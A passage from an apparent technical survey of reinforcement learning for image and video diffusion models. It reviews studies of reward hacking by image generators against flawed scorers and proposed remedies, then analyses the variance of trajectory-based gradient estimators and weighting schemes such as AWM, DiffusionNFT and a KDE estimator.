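*CoRe* (2026) measures this in a video model. Before training, its scorer already rated generated clips higher than real ones, with averages of 0.67 and 0.55. After 1,000 steps of training against the frozen scorer, the averages were 0.78 and 0.54, and a measure of motion in the generated clips had fallen from 68 to 28. The subject's appearance became slightly more consistent from frame to frame, which is easy when little moves.

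The most detailed study of still images is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues. They trained Janus-Pro-1B separately on three rewards: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, though the HPS-only run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

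Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, but results on checks of objects and meaning got worse. The images had vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, and misplaced or badly drawn objects. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM had the opposite effect, lowering the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores and producing plain scenes with one object in the middle. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but its images still looked oversaturated.

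Objects and bodies became deformed in all four runs. Tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, limbs were duplicated, and one picture showed a human body with a bear's head. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model showed similar trends.

Janus-Pro generates images token by token, so a denoising trajectory can't have caused the hacking. A flawed score and enough optimisation were sufficient. The experiment can't show whether training on a denoising trajectory makes hacking faster or worse in diffusion models.

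Hong and colleagues then tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of images they had collected. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. A scorer earned a point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
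| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance, which would give about 101 right answers out of 202, give or take 7. The aesthetics predictor did worse than chance, so training on it may favour flawed images. DeQA, which researchers often use as a held-out metric, missed malformed objects about half the time. Grounding DINO and ORM rarely preferred the flawed image, but in most pairs they gave both images the same score. If a detector already recognises a bent tennis racket, training on its score won't teach the image model to draw the racket straight.

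### A scorer for artefacts

The last row of the table is ArtifactReward, a scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill the gap. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and divides the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure improves the question, without retraining the model, using about 200 labelled images. In each round it finds images that the current question gets wrong, has a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that classify best. The final question mentions odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and it excludes deliberate artistic styles. The tuning images were much like the test images, so the 80% may be slightly too high.

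Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards made the pictures more realistic. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
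| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The HPS run counts as reward hacking by *GARDO*'s definition because it leaves the model less realistic and slightly less faithful than before. ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level. It usually lowered the aesthetic score somewhat, probably because saturated colours had inflated that score.

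In the smaller model, by contrast, every reward improved all three scores over the untrained version, even without ArtifactReward. HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and ArtifactReward brought it to 0.58. Apparently, a flawed reward model can still help a weak model because it has so much room to improve, while a stronger model has more to lose. However, all these scores come from a language model, with no human comparison to confirm them.

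### From tiny score differences to large advantages

Even small scoring errors can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Suppose four images are equally good and three of them score 0.300, but the fourth scores 0.302 because its colours are slightly stronger. The average is 0.3005 and the standard deviation is about 0.0009, so the colourful image gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. In the worked example of a Flow-GRPO update, the best image scored three times as high as the second-best image but got an advantage of only +1.67.

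The exponential solution shows what this does to the KL penalty. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, dividing the scores by it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/(\beta\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is almost 350 times smaller than the 0.3 in the earlier group. This makes the penalty almost 350 times weaker relative to the scorer's preferences, on a prompt where those preferences are least meaningful.

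Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the effect an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, on HPSv2 scores and, in a separate run, on UnifiedReward scores. HPSv2 scores kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated at around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 also gave more tightly clustered scores within a group, which fits the explanation, but two scorers are too few to establish a pattern.

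The explanation does not fit every implementation. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the average of each prompt's group but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the colourful image gets an advantage of 0.005 instead of 1.73. Near-ties then have hardly any influence unless the scores are close together across all prompts. Liu and colleagues still saw hacking, so amplification within groups cannot be its only cause.

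### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO, the remedy that Wang, Li and colleagues propose, drops the scores. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group and picks the better one. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(x^i \succ x^j)$$

where $G$ is the number of images and the indicator is 1 if image $i$ beats image $j$. In a group of eight, a consistent judge produces win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

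Training then divides the win rates by their standard deviation, as it did with the scores. The best of eight images therefore gets an advantage of about 1.53, whether it is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them. Win rates do limit the effect of a single outlier, whose advantage could reach 2.65 with scores, and they base each image's reward on seven comparisons instead of one score. But an arbitrary ranking can still affect training as much as a meaningful one.

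The main test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts that Wang, Li and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each picture meets specific requirements, and its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators in 83% of 400 sampled checks.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
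| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO leads in every column, and its sample images keep the style of the original model. The row above it is more informative, because there the researchers kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. This added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the dedicated pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured gain came from a better judge. The conversion did visibly reduce the drift towards dark images, which is the main evidence for the researchers' view that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor.

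The HPSv2 row supports an earlier warning about related metrics. The model in that row follows prompts less well than the original and produces oversaturated pictures, yet its PickScore and aesthetic score both went up.

Wang, Li and colleagues also flipped 10% of the judge's decisions at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9, so the method tolerates random noise. But hacking exploits consistent errors, and a judge that always prefers darker pictures would still give those pictures high win rates. The method adds a modest amount of time to training. Scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 instead of 5 with sixteen.

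### Larger scorers and more votes

Larger scorers may be harder to exploit, but the evidence for this in *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is weak. Wu and colleagues trained scorers with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images and answer "yes" or "no" to whether one was better, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The rewards of the generated images stayed more varied during training with the larger scorers, and Wu and colleagues concluded that large scorers resist hacking. Varied rewards suggest that the images have not all become alike, but they don't show that the highest-scoring images are good.

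A reward model of about the same size brought no real improvement when used alone. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a public site where users compare images. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, then had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with the original model's images. At its best, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons. It lost more often than it won on faithfulness to the prompt, and its win rate there fell as training went on. The researchers suggest that a single score lets gains in beauty offset missing content.

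This experiment used DiffusionNFT, a forward-process method, so training on the denoising trajectory can't be the cause. It also divided the rewards by a batch-wide standard deviation, so amplification within groups is probably not the cause either.

Training the scorer on more votes did help once other rewards were in place. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Each figure comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only the broad trend is reliable.

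The direction of a scorer's errors can matter more than its accuracy. Lee and colleagues examined a reward that uses no outside scorer. It adds noise to a generated picture and measures how accurately the model can predict that noise, on the assumption that predictions are more accurate for pictures that fit the prompt. But plain pictures are easier to denoise whether or not they fit the prompt. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, its pictures became simpler and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

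Their replacement compares the model's error without the prompt to its error with the prompt:

$$D = \log \text{error}(\text{no prompt}) - \log \text{error}(\text{prompt})$$

A plain background lowers both errors by a similar proportion, so its effect largely cancels. The new reward ranks the more correct of two images higher only 60% of the time on GenEval prompts and 63% on prompts that ask for text. Training on it still improved all eight external metrics, with text accuracy rising from 0.63 to 0.70. Unlike a consistent bias toward plain backgrounds, random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of images.

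### Combining scorers

Combining several scorers can reduce the effect of weaknesses they don't share. In the exponential solution, averaging the scores averages their errors, so an image that only one scorer overrates gains less than it would under that scorer alone. Averaging doesn't discourage a flaw that none of them penalises, which is why HPS and Grounding DINO together still allowed malformed objects. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 likewise reduced the damage to FLUX.1-dev without eliminating it. Combined scores also don't reward variety unless developers add a separate diversity term.

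The weights in the sum cause further trouble because the scorers conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a model on CLIP's score alone for 400 steps. That score rose by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. The researchers also measured how often four scorers agreed with people's choices between images. The two they call weak, CLIP and HPS, agreed 60% and 73% of the time, while the two they call strong, the newer ICT and HP, agreed about 88% of the time.

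Ba and colleagues argue that hacking arises because prompts differ in how high a good image can score, while training aims at one target for all of them. However, the usual loss is a constant minus the weighted scores, and the constant has no effect on the gradient. The problem is therefore that training keeps pushing scores higher even once an image is as good as its prompt allows.

The method gives training a stopping point. For each prompt, the original model generates 50 images, and the trainer keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image in the set is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier using optimal transport, a technique that matches one set of points to another with the least total movement. GPT-4o periodically inspects the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds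 any, the trainer drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Once only strong scorers remain, the frontier can move as the model improves.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48.0% of the resulting images beat the original model's on both strong scorers, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative. Ten annotators preferred the resulting images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, and to images from one of the weighted sums in 80%. They preferred them to images from training on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having one good scorer.

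Some conflict remained, as only 17.1% of images improved on all four scorers. CLIP, which measures fit to the prompt, scored the new image above the original just 43.6% of the time. The experiments backpropagated gradients through the scorers, which tends to exploit a scorer's flaws more directly than policy gradients do, so the results may not carry over to Flow-GRPO.

### Checklists and vetoes

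Ban and colleagues combined their preference scorer with rubric rewards. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 10,000 prompts, with an average of 18 questions, such as whether the picture contains a mandala and whether the mandala is symmetrical. During training, a vision-language model answered the questions, and the share of "yes" answers was the rubric reward. If the mandala was missing, any question about its symmetry counted as failed.

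The table shows how often each version beat the original FLUX.2-dev, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% |
| Same, with a penalty for unrequested content on every prompt | 60.5% |
| Same, with that penalty only on strict prompts | 64.2% |
| Strict-prompt version plus hack detectors as an extra reward | 52.6% |
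| Strict-prompt version plus hack detectors as a veto | 63.5% |
| Average of the weights from the 64.2% and 63.5% models | 66.0% |

Each addition to the reward fixed one problem but exposed another. The checklist alone produced washed-out pictures. Combining it with the preference score restored the requested content, but encouraged the model to add objects that made the content easier to recognise. For example, one prompt described toys visible only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the model put a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist that penalised unrequested content removed such additions, but it also emptied the background on some prompts, so the researchers applied it only where the user had asked for something exact.

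They then examined 205 of the best model's failures and found two recurring hacks. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. They wrote a detector for each hack. The garbled-text detector uses only the new picture, while the realism detector compares it with the original model's version, because excessive realism is hard to judge in isolation.

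How the detectors entered the reward made a large difference. As an extra reward for clean images, they gave the model one more score to maximise, and the win rate fell to 52.6%. As a veto, a detector only cancels an image's above-average preference score:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

where $z$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a hack. Avoiding the hack earns nothing, so the model can't gain by pleasing the detector.

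Even with the veto, the overall win rate was no higher than without detectors. The model with the veto won more comparisons on clean text and faithfulness, and the one without won more on composition and style. Averaging the two models' weights combined some of their strengths.

In blind comparisons by Arena users, the averaged model scored 1202, 69 points above FLUX.2-dev's 1133. This is strong evidence of a real improvement, though the preference scorer was trained on votes from the same site. On Ideogram 4, a stronger starting model, the gain was about 20 points, and training made text rendering worse until the researchers added a reward for it. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the averaged FLUX.2-dev's win rate was 57.2% instead of 66.0%.

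The detectors also cover only the two hacks that people had already found, so each new hack requires another audit and training run. *CoRe* instead proposes updating the scorer alongside the generator, so that the scorer keeps learning from the images it is currently scoring. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a scorer and a generator that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots.

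## Why does learning from the full denoising trajectory give noisy updates?

Even with a perfect scorer, trajectory-based methods would give noisy updates because they estimate each update from a limited number of rollouts. Fan and colleagues proved that these estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. When the variance, or spread, of the estimates is high, a developer must either generate more images per update or accept more erratic training.

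Recording the trajectory adds variance of its own. Write $\tau$ for a full trajectory and $x_0$ for the finished image. The probability of an image is the total probability of all the trajectories that end in it. Differentiating that total, then dividing by it, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big|\,x_0\big]$$

In words, the gradient for the finished image is the average of the gradients for all the trajectories that could have produced it. A trajectory-based method uses only the one that happened to occur. The scorer rates nothing but the finished image, so all these trajectories share the same advantage $A$, and the law of total variance splits the variance of the estimate in two:

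$$\text{Var}\big(A\,\nabla\log p(\tau)\big) = \text{Var}\big(A\,\nabla\log p(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[A^2\,\text{Var}(\nabla\log p(\tau)\mid x_0)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance of an estimator that uses only the finished image. The second measures how much the estimate varies among trajectories that end in the same image, and it can't be negative. *TeamFlowRL* (2026), which trains flow-matching controllers for teams of robots and game characters, includes the same result.

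Nobody can build the better estimator for a diffusion model because it requires the probability of the finished image, which is unavailable. The equation also doesn't determine the size of the second term, which could be zero or much larger than everything else.

### A chain of ten steps

A toy example shows what the size depends on. Suppose the picture is a single number that starts at zero. Each of $T$ steps adds an independent Gaussian draw $z_k$ with variance 1, and the finished number $x_0$ is the sum of these draws. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is currently zero and shifts the mean of some of the draws.

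Suppose first that $\theta$ shifts only the first step. The gradient of the trajectory's log-probability is then $z_1$, which has variance 1. The finished number has mean $\theta$ and variance $T$, so the gradient of its log-probability is $x_0/T$, which is the average of all the draws and has variance $1/T$. With ten steps, the trajectory's gradient therefore has ten times the variance of the finished number's gradient.

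For instance, the first draw might be 1.5 and the other nine might add up to −2.0, so the finished number is −0.5. If that number scores well, the trajectory estimator raises $\theta$ with a strength of 1.5 times the advantage because the first draw was high, even though the later draws cancelled it. The finished number is slightly low, which is weak evidence for lowering $\theta$, and the corresponding gradient is only −0.05.

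Now suppose that $\theta$ shifts every step equally. The trajectory's gradient is the sum of the draws. The finished number has mean $T\theta$ and variance $T$, so its gradient is also the sum of the draws. The two estimators are identical, so using the full trajectory adds no noise to the update.

In general, if $\theta$ shifts step $k$ by $a_k\theta$, the ratio of the two variances is $T\sum a_k^2 / (\sum a_k)^2$. For ten steps:

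| Steps that $\theta$ shifts | Variance from the trajectory | Variance from the finished number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, equally | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The first five | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| The first only | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The first up, the second down | 2 | 0 | unlimited |

In the last row, $\theta$ has no effect on the finished number because its two shifts cancel. The correct gradient is zero, but the trajectory estimator still gives $\theta$ random updates. Learning from the full trajectory therefore hurts most when a parameter changes the intermediate steps much more than the final image.

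The weights of a real network probably fall between these cases. The network receives the noise level as an input, so changing one weight can affect some steps much more than others. However, the toy chain's ratios can't serve as estimates for an image model, because a real model's output at each step also depends on what the earlier steps produced, which the toy chain leaves out.

Including the reward also changes the ratio. If the reward is the finished number itself and $\theta$ shifts only the first of ten steps, the correct gradient is 1. The trajectory estimate, $x_0 z_1$, has variance 11, while the estimate from the finished number, $x_0^2/10$, has variance 2, so the ratio is 5.5 instead of ten.

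### A noisy target

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM) locates the extra variance in a single denoising step. Its main theorem shows that DDPO performs denoising score matching, the form of regression used to pretrain diffusion models. The "score" here is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, not the reward, and it is easy to convert to and from the velocity. DDPO takes its regression target from the next noisy image in the trajectory, whereas pretraining takes it from the finished image.

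The updates are noisy because making a recorded step more probable pulls the prediction towards the next noisy image, including the random noise that the sampler added at that step.

Suppose one number in the image array is 0.2 at $t=0.5$ and 0.8 in the finished image. The velocity target in pretraining would be $(0.2-0.8)/0.5 = -1.2$, and suppose the model already predicts this. With steps of size 0.1 and the amount of sampler noise that exactly reverses the noising process, the centre of the next step is 0.4, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. An ordinary draw of −0.5 takes the number to −0.1. Later steps bring it back up to 0.8, and the image scores well. Training on the recorded step pulls the predicted velocity towards +1.3, the velocity that would have put the centre at −0.1, even though the finished image gives a target of −1.2, in the opposite direction.

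*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. In a trajectory-based method, a positive reward strengthens the direction towards a sampled intermediate image, which can differ from the direction towards the image that earned the reward.

The random draws have an average of zero, so over many samples the two targets lead to the same answer. *Advantage Weighted Matching* proves that they have the same optimum and that the noisy target has a larger variance. If $s$ is the noise level of the next image, the excess for each number in the array is

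$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2 s^2}{t^2\,\big[t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big]}$$

This is zero when $s=0$, where the next image is the finished one, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches $t$. At $t=0.5$, a sampler with ten equal steps has $s=0.4$, which gives an excess of 3.2. With forty steps, $s$ is 0.475 and the excess is 18. For comparison, the target from the finished image has a total variance of 4 at $t=0.5$, including the part that the network can predict.

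Finer steps make the target at each step noisier, but they also reduce its weight in the update. The log-probability of a step weights the error in the target roughly in proportion to the step size $h$, while the variance of the target grows roughly as $1/h$. Each step therefore contributes about $h^2 \times 1/h = h$ to the variance of the update, and there are $1/h$ steps, so the total variance stays about the same. Choi and colleagues caution that a fair comparison of complete updates requires consistent assumptions about sampling and weights.

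*Advantage Weighted Matching* also tests the theorem without reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two collections of small pictures, using the same architecture and settings but different targets. The noisy target moved the model in the right direction, but training took substantially longer to reach a given quality, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. At one high noise level on CIFAR-10, the measured variance was 597 for the target from the finished picture and 890,747 for the noisy target.

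That ratio of about 1,500 describes only the target, before any weighting, so it doesn't measure the excess variance in a reinforcement learning update. The data also favour the clean target, whose measured variance was zero at low noise levels, probably because a slightly noisy picture from a finite collection can match only one original.

The theorem leaves out the error from finite step sizes and assumes that the sampler adds exactly enough noise to reverse the noising process. Flow-GRPO's sampler usually adds less. Under the theorem's assumptions, the result extends to updates weighted by the advantage. For the first update after a rollout, DDPO's average gradient at each noise level points the same way as the gradient from the finished image. The two differ only by a positive factor, which depends on the noise level and matters a great deal.

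Once the model changes after the rollout, the finished-image approach needs an importance ratio for the whole image, usually estimated from the ELBO. Choi and colleagues point out that these estimates are also biased and have high variance, so discarding the trajectory doesn't automatically give the ideal estimator from the first equation.

### Replacing the fresh noise with a value gradient

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole update. It starts with the usual objective and its KL penalty, applied to trajectories with infinitely many tiny steps. A single such trajectory has no ordinary probability, but its likelihood ratio between two models is still defined as long as both use the same sampler noise.

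Differentiating this ratio produces the gradient behind Flow-GRPO. Its main part is a stochastic integral, which is a sum over tiny steps with a random increment in each:

$$A(x_0)\int \sqrt{2\tilde w_t}\;\Delta v\cdot dw$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between the current model's velocity and the rollout model's, $dw$ is the fresh noise, and $\tilde w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level and the sampler. The integral multiplies every random draw in the trajectory by the same final advantage.

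Most of those draws had little to do with the score. The useful signal is the slight tendency of certain draws to lead to better images, and Xu and colleagues express this tendency through a value function:

$$V_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[A(x_0)\mid x_t = x]$$

$V_t(x)$ is the average advantage of the finished images that the sampler could produce from the noisy image $x$. Its gradient, $\nabla V_t$, gives the direction in which to change $x$ to increase that average. When the sampler adds noise $g\sqrt h\,z$ in a small step, the expected advantage changes by about $g\sqrt h\,z\cdot\nabla V_t$. Multiplying the final advantage by $z$ and averaging over the draws gives $g\sqrt h\,\nabla V_t$, because the other terms average to zero.

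The main theorem applies this argument to the whole trajectory. The stochastic integral has the same average as

$$\int (1+\eta_t)\,\Delta v\cdot\nabla V_t\,dt$$

where $\eta_t$ sets the strength of the sampler noise. A value of 0 gives an ODE sampler, and a value of 1 exactly reverses the noising process. The new integral no longer contains the random draws. In the toy chain with the finished number as the reward, the value function has a slope of exactly 1. Someone who knew that slope would get the correct gradient every time, whereas $x_0z_1$ gets it only on average and with a variance of 11.

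In practice the value gradient has to be estimated too, and the methods differ in how they do so. Flow-GRPO in effect uses $A\,z/(g\sqrt h)$, which contains the full noise of the draw. AWM and DiffusionNFT use the finished image instead:

$$-\frac{1-t}{t}\,A\left(\frac{x_t-x_0}{t}-v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)\right)$$

The bracket compares the velocity implied by this finished image with the rollout model's prediction. If the image scored well, the estimate points from the noisy image towards the features that distinguish this result from the average. On this account, trajectory-based and forward-process methods follow the same principle of reinforcement learning, and variance explains much of the gap in their performance.

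Xu and colleagues add a third estimator. For each noisy image, it averages over all the finished images in the group, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced that noisy image. They call it the KDE estimator, after kernel density estimation, a standard way of smoothing data.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, basing the estimator on the finished image instead of fresh noise reduced its variance by a factor of 13.8. The KDE estimator reduced the remaining variance by 67.5%. The tests used four prompts, 128 trajectories per prompt and 40 denoising steps. Squared bias made up less than 2% of the total error in every case, so almost all the error came from variance.

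This is direct evidence that the excess is large in a real image model, although four prompts and one scorer are a narrow basis for the exact figure. Xu and colleagues took the measurement under conditions that suit the theorem, with $\eta_t=1$, whereas their trajectory-based training runs used 10 steps and $\eta_t=0.225$. By the formula, the variance of the fresh-noise estimator is proportional to $1/(\eta_t h)$, which is 40 in the measurement and 44 in those runs, so the estimator should be about equally noisy in both. But the value function also depends on the sampler, so the ratio of 13.8 may not carry over to those runs.

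Reducing the sampler noise gives the scorer cleaner images but makes each random draw less informative. By the same formula, lowering $\eta_t$ from 0.225 to 0.005 would increase the variance 45-fold. In the experiments, the fresh-noise estimator did perform better at 0.225, while the KDE estimator was stable at both settings.

The derivation also assumes that the model has hardly changed since the rollout, so that the probability ratio for the whole trajectory stays near 1, which is a strong assumption for images. Xu and colleagues show that the ratio always averages 1 but is almost certain to be below 1 when the array is large, because a few enormous values balance many tiny ones. In their illustration, the logarithm of the ratio was typically about −0.010 times the number of entries in the array, so a typical ratio for 2,048 entries is about one in a billion. Flow-GRPO avoids this extreme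 by using a separate ratio for each step.

Whole-trajectory ratios are noisier in theory, but the noise can be small enough for them to work well when the output is small. An action for a robot or a game character, for example, contains far fewer numbers than an image. *TeamFlowRL* compared one ratio for all ten denoising steps with step-by-step clipping and with an averaged ratio. The whole-trajectory ratio gave the best final result in two of three test configurations and was not much worse in the third. The alternatives also used recorded trajectories, so the test doesn't show how a method without them would have done.

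### A less noisy estimator that failed

Variance is not the whole problem, because replacing the fresh-noise estimator with the finished-image one was not enough on its own. On PickScore, Xu and colleagues compared the original stochastic objective, the finished-image estimator with the weights from its derivation, and the same estimator with AWM's weights. The second version became unstable and eventually failed, but the third learned much faster than the original.

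The inherited weights give nearly clean images far too much influence. At $\eta_t=1$, the finished-image estimator enters the update with a factor proportional to $(1-t)/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. Flow-GRPO's factor grows only as the square root of that ratio. The table shows both factors relative to their values at $t=0.5$.

| Noise level $t$ | Flow-GRPO | Finished-image estimator, inherited weights | Finished-image estimator, AWM's weights |
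|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 49 | 1 |

From $t=0.9$ to $t=0.1$, the influence of a training example rises 9-fold in Flow-GRPO and 81-fold in the version that failed. This may be why the less noisy estimator was less stable, though Xu and colleagues did not test that explanation separately. Swapping the estimators without changing the weights would have removed one source of instability and made another worse.

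The inherited weights follow correctly from the objective, and the ELBO gives the velocity error the same weight, $(1-t)/t$. *Advantage Weighted Matching* reports that a constant weight, or one equal to $t$, works better in practice, and notes that the weights that give the best likelihood have often not produced the best-looking images.

Reweighting the noise levels means the update is no longer the exact gradient of the expected reward, though the contribution from each level still points in the right direction on average. If the network could adjust its velocity at each noise level separately, reweighting would affect only how fast each level learned. But the levels share one network, so reweighting also changes the direction of training. The successful methods accept this because reweighting makes training more stable.

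### Keeping the weights bounded

Based on this observation, Xu and colleagues propose a design rule called the scale-bounded principle. The size of an update, which is the estimator multiplied by its weight and the step size, should stay below a fixed limit at every noise level. AWM and DiffusionNFT satisfy this rule, as does GRPO-Guard, which still trains on the recorded trajectory but rescales its steps. All three outperform Flow-GRPO, which breaks the rule.

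Four methods that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a general rule, but GRPO-Guard's place on the list shows that a developer can correct the weights without giving up the trajectory. The advantage of newer methods over Flow-GRPO is therefore not a clean measure of the trajectory's harm.

The rule also leaves open which bounded weight to use. Xu and colleagues tested weights of the form $t^\alpha$ for the part of the update that follows the reward. A larger $\alpha$ shifts training towards the noisy early steps. The fresh-noise estimator was not very sensitive to this choice and did slightly better with a weight of $t$. For the finished-image estimator, a larger $\alpha$ improved stability, but training still needed a falling learning rate. The KDE estimator became stable without one.

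A second weight applies to the squared difference between the velocities of the current model and the rollout model, which generated the images. This term normally keeps the two models close, and it matters only once the current model has moved away from the rollout model. Weights that included the advantage made training unstable with all three estimators, probably because a negative advantage reverses the term's sign, so training on a bad image rewards the model for moving away from the rollout model in any direction. For the finished-image and KDE estimators, the best weight was $(1-t)^\alpha$, which constrains the model more strongly on nearly clean images. The fresh-noise estimator did well without this term.

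The most useful ablation changes one component at a time. It starts with DiffusionNFT on PickScore, without the penalty that normally keeps the model close to a slowly moving average of its own weights.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT without its stabilising penalty | Unstable, failed after 60 GPU-hours |
| Same, with the KDE estimator | More stable, but worse performance |
| Same, with the new weight on the reward part | More stable and better performance |
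| Same, with both new weights | PickScore of 23.52 after 60 GPU-hours |
| Original DiffusionNFT with its penalty | PickScore of 23.38 after 160 GPU-hours |

The trajectory can't be blamed for every collapse, since DiffusionNFT (first row) discards it and still failed without its penalty. In the second row, lower variance improved stability but made the results worse. Both new weights were needed for the final score.

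The KDE estimator works best with its bandwidth setting above the value that minimizes variance. In theory, that value is 1, but an image array has so many entries that the estimator then tends to jump from one finished image to another between neighbouring denoising steps. Xu and colleagues used a bandwidth of about 33, which increases both variance and bias but makes the targets change more smoothly, and this made training more stable.

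Their final method trains on the noisy images recorded during the rollout, as trajectory-based training usually does, but it takes its targets from the finished images and ignores the fresh noise in each step. Reusing the recorded images saves one network evaluation at each trained noise level compared with DiffusionNFT, which cut the time per epoch from 115 seconds to 97. The noise in the updates therefore comes from treating each random step as something to imitate or avoid, not from storing the trajectory.

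With three random seeds, the final method reached an average PickScore of 23.56 after 72 GPU-hours, compared with 23.22 for DiffusionNFT. Scores differed by only about 0.01 between seeds, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A higher PickScore could still reflect reward hacking, so Xu and colleagues asked eight people to compare images for 30 prompts without knowing which method had made them. The final method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. In this small test, people preferred images from the final method, which trains on the recorded steps, to those from DiffusionNFT, which discards them. The test did not compare the methods at equal reward, so the difference may come from how far each had trained.

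## Why does clipping fail to restrain updates across denoising steps?

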